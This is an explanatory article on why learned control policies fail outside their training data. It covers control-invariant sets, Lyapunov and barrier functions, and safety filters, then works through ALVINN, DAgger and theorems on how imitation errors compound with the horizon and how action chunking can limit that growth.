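# Out-of-distribution failure of learned control policies, and control-invariant sets

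## Policies, training distributions and control-invariant sets

A control policy is a rule that chooses what a machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes, how far a robot arm turns at the elbow, or how much insulin a pump delivers. Engineers long derived such rules by hand from the machine's equations of motion. A learned control policy comes instead from data, such as recordings of a person doing the task or the machine's own trial and error. Learning works for machines that are too complicated to model well by hand, but the policy can output wrong actions in situations unlike those in the data. This is called out-of-distribution failure.

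Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems over time. Its main tool for reasoning about where a system may safely go is the control-invariant set, a set of states that some controller can keep the system inside forever. Researchers developed the theory for machines with known equations and known hazards. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have tried to extend it to learned policies, where the exact equations are unknown and nobody can list in advance the states in which the policy will err.

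### States, actions and training data

The state s of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the action taken, determines what happens next. For a car on a straight road, the state can be its position and speed. The action a is whatever the controller sets, such as the braking force. The dynamics are a function f that gives the next state from the current state and action, s' = f(s, a). A policy π maps the current state to an action, a = π(s). If the system cannot measure its state directly, the policy maps an observation, such as a camera image, to an action.

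The policy outputs an action, the dynamics produce a new state, and that state becomes the policy's next input. This closed-loop operation separates control from most other uses of machine learning. A policy that steers badly changes the states it will have to handle a second later, whereas an image classifier can mislabel one photograph without affecting the next.

The data for a learned policy are records of states and actions, often with the state that followed. They are in effect samples from a probability distribution P(s, a), called the training distribution. Its density is high where records cluster and close to zero where there are hardly any. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) counts a state and action as in-distribution if P(s, a) is at least a chosen density level c, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is lower. Nothing changes abruptly at c, and two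 designers with the same data may choose different levels. P itself is unknown, so in practice another learned model has to estimate it.

Kang and colleagues point out that a policy's output can be wrong even when its input is in-distribution. Suppose half of the drivers in the data passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that averages their steering will head straight for the obstacle, even though the data contain many examples of that state. A policy can also be right where data density is low, but the main reason for expecting a good output is missing there.

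Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, attributes out-of-distribution errors to training that optimizes a model only for correct predictions on the training data. A typical procedure searches for the policy π that minimizes the sum of (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)² over the recorded state-action pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ). A state that never occurs in the records adds no term to that sum, so two policies that agree on every recorded state have the same sum, however much they differ elsewhere.

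Suppose, for example, that the data contain three states, 0, 1 and 2, with the actions 0, 1 and 2. The rules a = s and a = s + s(s − 1)(s − 2) both fit them perfectly. At s = 1.5, between the data points, the two rules give 1.5 and 1.125, which may be close enough to work with. At s = 10 they give 10 and 730. Most training methods tend to produce smooth, simple functions and would arrive at something like a = s here, and learned policies do often extrapolate tolerably. But that tendency comes from the method rather than the data, and it helps only if the correct policy is also smooth and simple.

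### Two ways to leave the data

A policy's own actions can take it outside its training distribution. Suppose a car's policy learned from careful drivers who kept to the middle of the lane. At 20 m/s, a heading error of one degree moves the car about 35 cm sideways in one second and, if uncorrected, about a metre in three. Careful drivers are rarely a metre off centre, so the data contain few examples of how to recover from there. The policy's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong and take the car further out. This process, in which small action errors lead to less familiar states and then to larger errors, is called compounding error. The shift away from the training data caused by the policy's own actions is called policy-induced shift.

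External shift comes from a change in the world or in the sensors, such as snow covering the lane markings or a mechanic mounting the camera at a new angle. Either f has changed or the same state now produces a different observation, whereas policy-induced shift can happen while f stays as it was during training.

A controller can in principle avoid policy-induced shift, because other actions would have kept the system among familiar states. External shift, such as snowfall, happens whatever the controller does, and a density check can miss it. If the state consists only of position and speed, a car braking on ice may have an ordinary position, speed and action. P(s, a) is then high, but the next state is very different from the one in the data. Kang and colleagues assume a fixed, deterministic f, so their guarantees concern policy-induced shift.

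### A car and a wall

A car with fully known dynamics drives along a straight road towards a wall 100 m from the start. It can decelerate at up to 5 m/s² and cannot reverse. The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, which here are all positions beyond 100 m.

A car at speed v needs v²/(2·5) metres to stop. At 50 m and 20 m/s it needs 40 m, so it can stop at 90 m. At 70 m and 20 m/s it still needs 40 m but has only 30 m before the wall, so it can no longer avoid a crash. Even under full braking, it reaches the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. Such a state is irrecoverable, meaning that it lies outside the failure set but every sequence of actions from it leads into that set. Robotics papers often call this an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines one, for aircraft near mountains,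 as a state from which every feasible path eventually passes through a forbidden state.

Such states occur in tests of driving software. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts obstacles into the path of automated driving models, counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the car's recorded path can prevent it. At a look-ahead time of half a second, 22% of the samples in one of its two collections and 28% in the other met that criterion. None did at longer look-ahead times.

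The driver of the car needs a set of states that avoids the wall and that the car never has to leave. *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets* (Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues, 2026) defines a set C as control-invariant if for every state s in C there is an allowed action a such that f(s, a) is also in C. Kang and colleagues instead require an infinite sequence of actions that keeps the system in C. The two definitions are equivalent. If every state in C has an action that leads back into C, the controller can keep choosing such actions forever. Conversely, if an infinite sequence exists, its first action leads to a state in C.

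For the car the set is

position + v²/(2·5) ≤ 100.

To see why, let q be the left-hand side, which is the position where the car would stop under full braking. If the car brakes at b m/s², its position grows at the rate v while v²/10 shrinks at the rate vb/5, so q changes at the rate v(1 − b/5). Under full braking, b = 5 and that rate is zero. A car with q at or below 100 can therefore keep q constant until it stops, either short of the wall or just touching it. No permitted b makes the rate negative, so a car with q above 100 cannot lower q. The set is therefore control-invariant, and it is the largest such set that avoids the failure set.

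*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same formula with other numbers, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also illustrates the idea with a car and a wall. This is nearly the simplest example of a system that can be safe now but unable to stay safe.

In general, there is a largest control-invariant set that avoids the failure set, which is the union of all such sets. This union is control-invariant because each state keeps the safe action it already had. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) call it the viability kernel in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*. Every state outside both the kernel and the failure set is irrecoverable. Finding the kernel takes a line of algebra for the car, but heavy computation for most machines.

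### Why looking one step ahead fails

A safety rule that forbids only those actions that would cause a collision at the next step can act too late. Suppose the car chooses an action once per second, starting at 50 m and 20 m/s. Coasting takes it to 70 m, short of the wall, so the rule permits it. Coasting again takes it to 90 m, which the rule also permits. At 90 m, even full braking would carry the car another 17.5 m within the next second and into the wall, so the rule forbids every available action. To avoid the collision, the car had to brake two decisions earlier, at 50 m.

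Looking further ahead would help, but Massiani and colleagues note that the necessary horizon is unknown in advance, and Kang adds that predicting whole trajectories at every step is often too slow while the machine is running. Checking the next state against the control-invariant set, instead of against the wall, avoids both problems. One step is enough because the looking ahead was done when the set was computed. Coasting from 50 m fails this check because q would be 70 + 40 = 110, which is more than 100. Full braking passes because it leads to 67.5 m at 15 m/s, where q is 90.

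A component that does this check is called a safety filter. It passes the policy's action if the action keeps the system in the control-invariant set, and otherwise substitutes one that does. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that such filters are independent of the policy, which makes them attractive for learned policies that nobody can fully inspect.

They do depend on f, though. Suppose rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s². A car at 50 m and 20 m/s now needs 80 m to stop. The old formula still gives q = 90, so the filter passes the state as safe even though no action can save the car. A designer can guard against this by computing the set for the worst braking the car might have, but this makes the set smaller and the car slower. The guarantee then holds as long as the real braking is never weaker than the designer assumed.

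### Lyapunov functions

The car's control-invariant set followed directly from the algebra. Lyapunov functions provide a more general way to find such sets, though they come from the study of stability, which concerns how a system behaves near a resting point.

An equilibrium is a state s that some action a leaves unchanged, so f(s, a) = s. A pendulum has one equilibrium hanging straight down and another balanced upright. An equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a system that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. The hanging equilibrium is stable, but the upright one is unstable without a controller because the slightest push makes the pendulum fall.

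Checking the condition directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories for an infinite time. Finding one suitable function avoids this. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, starts with a pendulum that has friction. The pendulum's motion has no convenient formula, but its total energy, kinetic plus potential, changes at the rate −bω², where ω is the angular speed and b is the friction coefficient. That rate is never positive, so the pendulum can never reach a state with more energy than it started with.

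A Lyapunov function generalizes energy. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it never increases as the system evolves. It applies to a system that runs by itself or under a fixed policy. When the action has yet to be chosen, the counterpart is a control Lyapunov function W, for which every state s has at least one action a with W(f(s, a)) ≤ W(s). Kang and colleagues also require W to be continuous and to grow without limit far from the equilibrium. Many control papers, including *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), use the same name for a function that meets a stricter condition, that some action makes it decrease at a guaranteed rate.

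The sublevel set of W at a value k is the set of all states s with W(s) ≤ k.

1. Start at any state s₀ in the sublevel set, so that W(s₀) ≤ k.
2. By the definition of W, some action leads to a state s₁ with W(s₁) ≤ W(s₀).
3. Then W(s₁) ≤ k, so s₁ is in the sublevel set too.
4. The same argument applies to s₁, to the state after it, and so on forever.

Every sublevel set of a control Lyapunov function is therefore control-invariant. For an ordinary Lyapunov function there is no action to choose, and the system stays in the sublevel set by itself. Stability also follows, because for any ε > 0 we can choose k > 0 small enough that the sublevel set fits inside the ball of radius ε around the equilibrium. Since W is continuous and zero at the equilibrium, a smaller ball of some radius δ fits inside the sublevel set. A system that starts in the smaller ball can then stay in the larger one.

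A single function W thus gives a family of nested control-invariant sets. To avoid a failure set, a designer can choose the largest k whose sublevel set does not intersect it. Tedrake describes finding W as potentially very difficult for interesting systems. Even the largest sublevel set that avoids the failure set may be much smaller than the viability kernel, because its shape is determined by W rather than by the failure set.

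Most of these ideas are old. Aleksandr Lyapunov defended his doctoral thesis on the stability of motion in October 1892 (MacTutor, *Aleksandr Mikhailovich Lyapunov*). In 1942, Mitio Nagumo published a paper in German giving necessary and sufficient conditions for the solutions of a differential equation to remain in a set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Bertsekas (1972) worked out when feedback can keep a system in a region for all time despite any disturbance within given bounds, in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*. Franco Blanchini's 1999 survey of set invariance became a standard reference.

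### Staying safe is not the same as settling down

A pendulum without friction conserves its energy. If it starts near the bottom, it stays near the bottom, so the equilibrium is stable, but it never comes to rest there. A system converges to the equilibrium, which is called asymptotic stability, if V strictly decreases at every other state.

Invariance is a weaker condition than either and doesn't require an equilibrium. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, give the example of systems whose quantities, once non-negative, remain so. A population that doubles every year stays non-negative without ever settling at a fixed value.

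Ames and colleagues argue that safety should be treated as invariance and that Lyapunov conditions are too strict for it. A controller that keeps a Lyapunov function from rising makes every sublevel set invariant, including the small ones around the equilibrium, although the task only requires staying inside one large set. The car's q changes at the rate v(1 − b/5), so requiring that q never rise would force a moving car to brake at full strength everywhere, even 90 m from the wall.

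Their remedy is the control barrier function, a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set and for which some action always keeps its rate of change at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly while it is large, but may not fall at all at the edge of the set, where it is zero. For the car, h can be 100 − q, with α(h) = h/2. At the start of the road and 20 m/s, h is 60 and may fall by up to 30 per second, so the car can coast, which lowers h by only 20 per second. At 40 m and the same speed, h is 20 and may fall by up to 10 per second, so the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. At 60 m and the same speed, h is zero and the car has to brake fully.

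Disturbances further widen the gap between staying safe and converging. Tedrake considers a system with one variable x that changes at the rate −x + x³ + d, where d is an unknown constant push between −1/4 and 1/4. If x starts between about −0.82 and 0.82, it stays in that interval whatever the push, but a push close to the maximum carries x out of the much smaller interval from −0.25 to 0.25. The larger interval is safe, although where x will end up inside it cannot be predicted without knowing d.

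All of this concerns what the machine can physically avoid, given f, regardless of where the policy's training data lie. A car that stands across two lanes 30 m from the start is in no danger from the wall, yet a policy that learned from ordinary driving may have no example of that state. A safety filter with the right f would stop the car before the wall whatever the policy did, but the policy would go on choosing badly while the car remained in unfamiliar states. Conversely, data that include crashes cover some irrecoverable states well. Kang and colleagues built their Lyapunov density models to address the danger of leaving the training data, with the high-density region of the data in place of the road short of the wall.

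## A road-following network that drifted off its training data

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a van along roads. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls this the seminal work in imitation learning, in which policies learn from an expert's demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, fits a policy to an expert's recorded observations and actions as if each record were an independent example. But once the policy drives, each steering error changes the next image. Pomerleau recognized this problem about two decades before anyone proved a theorem about it, and he worked around it by altering the camera images.

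### The van and its training images

The first version, which Pomerleau (1989) described in *ALVINN*, had 1,217 inputs. All but one came from a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and an 8 by 32 image from a laser range finder. The last indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings a moment earlier. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 steering outputs ranging from a sharp left turn to a sharp right turn. The van took the turn with the most active output.

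This version was trained on 1,200 artificial road scenes instead of human driving. A program drew the scenes and paired each with the turn that would bring the van back to the road centre. It varied the van's position on the road, so the training data included corrections from off-centre positions. After 40 passes through the scenes, the network came within two output units of the correct turn on about 90% of new artificial scenes. It also steered the real van along a 400 m path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

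Artificial scenes took hours to compute and did not always resemble real roads. Pomerleau recalls in a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, that a network trained on gently curving roads became confused at a sharp real bend. He therefore switched to behavior cloning, in which a person drove the van while the network learned to match the person's steering direction from the current camera image. The new network was smaller, with 960 camera inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 steering outputs.

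Like the careful drivers in the previous section, a good driver of the van never shows the network how to return to the middle of the road from the edge. Asking the driver to swerve on purpose would provide some examples of recovery, but the network would also learn to swerve.

Pomerleau instead had software shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 m. The shifts moved nearby parts of the road further than distant parts, as a real change of position would. For each shifted image, the software adjusted the driver's steering direction to correct for the apparent displacement. Including the original image, each frame gave 15 training examples, covering positions up to 1.75 m to either side of the van's actual path.

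Long straight stretches caused a different problem, because after many similar images the network would learn always to steer straight ahead and could no longer take bends. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 examples and replaced 15 of them at each frame, the 10 on which the network's error was lowest and 5 chosen at random. About 50 rounds were enough to train the network, which took roughly five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour. The network could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Separately trained networks drove on a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time.

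The method worked because the geometry of a road is simple. Pomerleau could calculate what the camera would see from half a metre further left and how the steering should change. Neither is easy to calculate for a robot hand that has half dropped a cup. Even on the road, the shifts covered only the errors he had anticipated, and a van three metres off its path was still outside the data. He did not report any drives by a network trained without the shifted images, so the ALVINN papers do not show how badly such a network would have drifted; that evidence came later, from a video game.

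### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Let a task last T steps, a number known as the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The expert's policy π\* is deterministic. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy π chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. This is the error that ordinary training measures and tries to reduce. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

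J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + εT².

The proof compares a run of the learned policy with a run of the expert.

1. Let εᵢ be the probability that the two policies disagree at step i when the expert is driving. Since ε is the average of these T probabilities, they add up to εT.
2. Until the learned policy first disagrees with the expert, it takes the same actions and reaches the same states with the same probabilities. The probability that its first disagreement comes at step i is therefore at most εᵢ.
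3. The probability that it has disagreed with the expert by any given step is at most the sum of the εᵢ up to that step, and so at most εT.
4. If it has not yet disagreed, the step costs what it would have cost the expert. If it has, the step costs at most 1 more. The expected extra cost is thus at most εT per step, or εT² over T steps.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler calculation for a policy that errs with probability ε at each step until its first mistake, and then errs at every later step. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total, counting the first. Summing the product of these two quantities over all t gives about 4.9 expected mistakes for ε = 0.001 and T = 100. If something corrected each mistake immediately, the expected number would be εT = 0.1.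 Doubling the horizon to 200 steps raises the two figures to 18.8 and 0.2.

The bound for T = 100 is 10, about twice the 4.9 in this example, because it also covers early mistakes. A policy that errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never again has the same average error of 0.001. If it never recovers from that mistake, its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so no smaller bound holds for all policies with that ε.

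The square comes from assuming that a mistake can spoil the rest of the run. Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon that reflects how long one mistake can propagate, rather than as the total number of decisions. If a car always gets back to its lane within 10 steps, each mistake leads to at most about 10 steps of error, however long the drive.

### Collecting data where the policy goes

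When a policy reaches states that the expert never visited, one remedy is to ask the expert what to do in them. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proposed training in several rounds, gradually shifting control from the expert to the learned policy. One version trains a separate policy for each time step, on the states that the earlier policies produce. This stops errors from compounding, but a drive with thousands of steps would need thousands of policies.

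Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found a way to do it with a single policy. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a supervised learning method fits a policy to the records.
2. The learned policy performs the task. For each state it reaches, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken. The algorithm records this action but does not carry it out.
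3. The new records join all the old ones, and the learning method fits a new policy to the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a chosen number of rounds, after which the designer keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

If the policy drifts towards the edge of the road, the next dataset contains views from the edge and the expert's corrections. Pomerleau had to guess which off-centre views the network would need, whereas DAgger collects them by letting the policy drive. Keeping the old records prevents a new policy from forgetting what the earlier ones learned.

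The guarantee depends on how much harm a single wrong action can do. Let u be the most that one such action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let ε_N be the error of the best single policy, in hindsight, on all the states that came up over N rounds. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + a constant.

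The argument again compares two runs. In one, the learned policy drives for t steps before the expert takes over, and in the other it drives for t + 1. The runs differ only in which policy chooses the action at step t + 1. This matters only if the policies disagree, in which case it adds at most u to the total loss. Going from a run driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the learned policy takes T such changes. With an error of 0.001 and T = 100, the main term is 0.1 if u = 1, 0.5 if u = 5, and 10 if u = 100. The last value equals the bound for behavior cloning.

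DAgger therefore helps when the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. When the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the expert correctly labels the state with full braking, but the car will hit the wall anyway. Only examples from further back, where braking would still have worked, can teach the policy to avoid the wall. A crash while collecting those examples does no damage in simulation but would wreck a car on a real road.

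The proof also assumes a learning method with properties that deep neural networks do not in general have, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well even when the formal conditions are not met.

### Karts, Mario and a forest

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. The policy was a linear function of a 25 by 19 pixel image and set the steering five times per second. A person supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

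Behavior cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries. Bagnell puts its failures at three to four per lap. SMILe, an earlier method that mixes the policies from all rounds at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

The usual checks on a learned model would have missed the problem. Bagnell notes that the cloned policy's error on held-out laps was close to its error on the training laps, so it had not memorized its data. But the held-out laps came from the same careful driver, so they had the same gap as the training laps. A linear policy was also capable of staying on the track, since DAgger found one that did.

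In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes jumped late and got stuck against the obstacle, because no example showed how to get out of that position. DAgger's policies encountered the position during training and learned to escape it. They travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. The average rose to 3,030 when the expert kept control part of the time in the early rounds, probably because fewer examples then showed Mario stuck in the same place.

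The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the policy read a word one letter at a time and used each guess to help with the next. Ignoring the previous letter gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, so errors had little opportunity to spread.

DAgger has also worked on a real machine. Bagnell describes a small drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees nearly as well as the pilot did. Many of its remaining crashes had a different cause, which was that the policy had no memory. The drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Corrections for the current image could not teach the policy to avoid a tree it no longer saw.

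### The price of asking an expert

DAgger needs an expert to label the states that a poor policy reaches. A planning program can easily label thousands of them. The task is harder for a person, who has to judge the right steering angle while the car goes somewhere else, without feeling the effect of the correction. In HG-DAgger, a variant that Kelly and colleagues proposed in 2019, the person instead watches, takes the controls when the policy seems about to fail, and drives until the danger has passed. The algorithm then trains the policy on these interventions. This is easier for the person and safer for the machine, but it relies on the person noticing the danger while recovery is still possible.

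Being able to query the expert does not always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learning method, even one that can query the expert during every run, there is some task with S states on which the expected shortfall after N runs is at least of the order of ST²/N. In a state the method has never visited, it has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, and in these worst-case tasks a wrong guess greatly increases the shortfall. DAgger's guarantee is no better when u is as large as T. Knowing the dynamics f let Rajaraman and colleagues reduce the shortfall to the order of ST^1.5/N for a deterministic expert.

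Roboticists still use interactive correction. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe DAgger as widely adopted. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots with learned models, list human supervision and resets among the main costs of real-world training, and discuss human takeover as a safety mechanism. They judge a robot's autonomy partly by how much human help it needs to carry out a task and recover from failures. They note that reducing this help saves money, but withholding it when the robot needs it can make the robot less safe. A failed attempt can also leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue, so that someone has to show it a new way forward or reset the scene.

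### When a longer task carries no extra penalty

Behavior cloning without correction can do better than the εT² bound. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that the penalty for a long horizon can disappear if the policy chooses among discrete actions and is trained with log loss. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to each recorded action. Its sum over a demonstration measures how likely the policy is to reproduce the expert's entire sequence of actions. Training therefore reduces p, the probability of departing from the expert at any point during a run.

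For a deterministic expert, p is at most of the order of the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, divided by the number of demonstrations. The horizon does not appear in this formula. If enough demonstrations bring p down to 1%, the average error per step is about 0.0001 in a task of 100 steps and about 0.00001 in a task of 1,000 steps, because each demonstration of the longer task contains ten times as many examples. The extra cost is at most pT, which is 1 for the shorter task and 10 for the longer one, or 1% of the maximum cost in both. If the error per step had stayed at 0.0001, the older bound for the longer task would have been 100.

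Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds, and a policy that has a given ε and cannot recover performs as badly as before. Only the rate at which ε falls with longer demonstrations changes. That change requires one policy to apply at every step, so that examples from early in a run also help later. The tasks behind Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound allow a different rule at each step, so the amount to be learned grows with T and the penalty returns.

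The expert's policy must also be among the candidates. That was impossible in the Mario experiment because the expert had access to the game's internal state, while the learned policy received only image features. Bagnell considers this assumption far too strict in general. If no candidate can copy the expert exactly, more demonstrations will not reduce p to zero, and the learned policy must still be able to respond well after a mistake.

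Steering angles and motor torques raise a further difficulty because they vary continuously. If a policy steers at 0.1201 when the expert steers at 0.12, the error is harmless, but these theorems count it as complete disagreement. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that when actions are continuous, a learner cannot in general match a deterministic expert exactly, so neither the 2010 bound nor the log-loss result carries over. The size of each error then matters, and they prove that small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even in a system that is stable by itself.

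## Imitation errors that grow exponentially in a stable system

Imitation errors can grow even in a system that damps disturbances on its own. The errors depend on the state, so the policy can amplify a deviation faster than the system damps it.

The notion of stability that Simchowitz and colleagues use compares two runs of the same system. One run starts at state s₁ and takes the actions a₁, a₂ and so on. The other starts at ŝ₁ and takes the actions â₁, â₂ and so on. The system has exponential incremental input-to-state stability if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every such pair of runs and every step t,

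‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖s₁ − ŝ₁‖ + Cρᵗ⁻¹‖a₁ − â₁‖ + Cρᵗ⁻²‖a₂ − â₂‖ + … + C‖aₜ − âₜ‖.

The bars stand for distance. The first term is what remains of the difference between the starting states, and each later term is what remains of a difference between actions. Older differences count for less because they have had longer to fade. This condition requires any two runs with the same actions to converge, wherever they start. It is much stricter than Lyapunov's definition, which only required a system that starts near an equilibrium to stay near it.

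A simple system that meets the definition has a single number x as its state and moves to x' = 0.9x + u under the action u, so C is 1 and ρ is 0.9. Two runs that start 1 apart and take the same actions are about 0.005 apart after 50 steps. If two runs instead start together and their actions differ by 0.01 at every step, they never get more than 0.1 apart.

Suppose the expert starts at x = 0 and stays there by always choosing u = 0. The data then contain only one state and one action, and the policy u = 0.2x reproduces them perfectly. But if a disturbance moves the system off zero, the next state under this policy is 0.9x + 0.2x = 1.1x. The deviation grows by 10% per step, or about 117-fold in 50 steps. The system still satisfies the definition, which limits only the effect of a given difference in actions, because here that difference grows with the state.

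In this example a learning method could prefer u = 0, which is safe, so the proof needs a case where the demonstrations rule out the safe choice.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues found pairs of systems that look the same in the expert's data but need opposite corrections outside it. In one pair, the state is two numbers, x and y, and the action is two numbers, u and v.

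| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems are stable if left alone. Each is also stable under its own expert, who brings x to zero in one step.

Suppose every demonstration starts at x = 0. Both experts then choose u = −0.6y and v = 0. In both systems x stays at zero and y shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The records are identical, and more of them would not help tell the two systems apart.

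Close to zero, a smooth policy is nearly linear. If it matches the records, it must have the form u = ax − 0.6y, where the records do not determine a. The next x is then (1.4 + a)x in system A and (−0.9 + a)x in system B. A deviation in x dies out in A only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a works for both. With the best compromise, a = −0.25, the deviation grows by 15% per step in either system and is about 1,080 times larger after 50 steps. Either expert's own rule would more than double the deviation at each step in the other system.

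Setting u and v to zero would be safe in both systems. In system A, this is safe because a rise in x lowers y, and a lower y pulls x back down. But the expert's u = −0.6y cancels y's effect on x. A policy that copies this term removes that feedback, and the demonstrations never include the correction the expert would use instead.

An initial error must still move x off zero. In the full proof, this error comes from the half of the runs that start in a separate region, where the right action is a complicated function of the state that no finite set of demonstrations determines exactly. The expert's first action there brings x to exactly zero, while the learned policy's first action misses zero slightly.

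### What the theorems rule out

Let ε be the error a good learning method can reach on the expert's own states. This error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The main theorem is that, for any method that returns smooth, deterministic policies, there is a system in the family on which the error in operation is at least of the order of 1.05ᵀε, where T is the horizon. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, so the training error would have to be about 130 times smaller to offset doubling the horizon from 100 steps.

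The theorem applies however the method uses the demonstrations. It covers both behavior cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded costs to choose actions but runs no new trials. It also holds if the policy adds random noise to its actions, provided the noise does not depend on the state.

The theorem depends on f being unknown. If f were known, a method could consider only policies that keep that system stable, and the error in operation would then stay proportional to the training error. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every method fails on at least one system, but not how common such systems are.

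The result is worse if the system is unstable without a controller. The error can grow like 2ᵀε even though the expert keeps the system stable. This applies to every method that learns only from the expert's runs, including methods that return random policies or policies with memory. A training error ε of one millionth would reach the order of 1 after T = 20 steps. The proof requires a number of state variables that grows only logarithmically with the horizon T.

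For stable systems, by contrast, the restriction to smooth policies without memory matters a great deal. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable system that has a coefficient of unknown sign. If the coefficient's size is 1.2, for example, the next state is either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x reaches zero within two steps in both cases. At worst, the first action makes the deviation 2.4 times as large and the second cancels it. Choosing randomly between the two actions at each step also works, and the chance that the state has not yet reached zero halves with each step.

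Nobody would control a robot arm like this, but popular robot policies have some of the same features. A diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, can produce actions whose randomness varies with the state. If a policy chooses several actions in advance, each action depends on how long ago the policy last received an observation.

### A simulation in which doing nothing worked better

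Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several methods on a simulated version of their stable system. The expert keeps one coordinate at zero, and they measured how far each policy let that coordinate drift. A behavior-cloned neural network accumulated large errors. As it trained, its error on held-out expert data, the usual check on a learned model, fell while its drift in operation rose. A diffusion policy drifted less, and less still when it executed four or eight actions at a time.

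Zero inputs and random inputs caused larger errors than the learned policies at first. The system damped those errors, so they did not accumulate, and both kinds of input ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. This does not make either a usable controller, because the measure counted only drift along one coordinate, not whether the actions resembled the expert's. But the result does mean that the instability came from the policies' feedback and not from the system.

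### Executing several actions per observation

If feedback causes the growth, using feedback less often may help. In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before observing again. Within a chunk the system runs in open loop, meaning the actions do not respond to changes in the state. Control engineers usually advise against this because the controller cannot react to surprises.

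Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that chunking can nevertheless prevent exponential growth. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The system is stable in open loop, in the sense of the formula above.
2. The predicted actions are those that some policy would take in some model of the system, and that policy keeps that model stable. The model may be wrong.
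3. The chunk is long enough. The required length grows only with the logarithm of C and of the policy's sensitivity to the state.

The total squared error in operation is then at most a constant times the training error, and the constant does not depend on the horizon.

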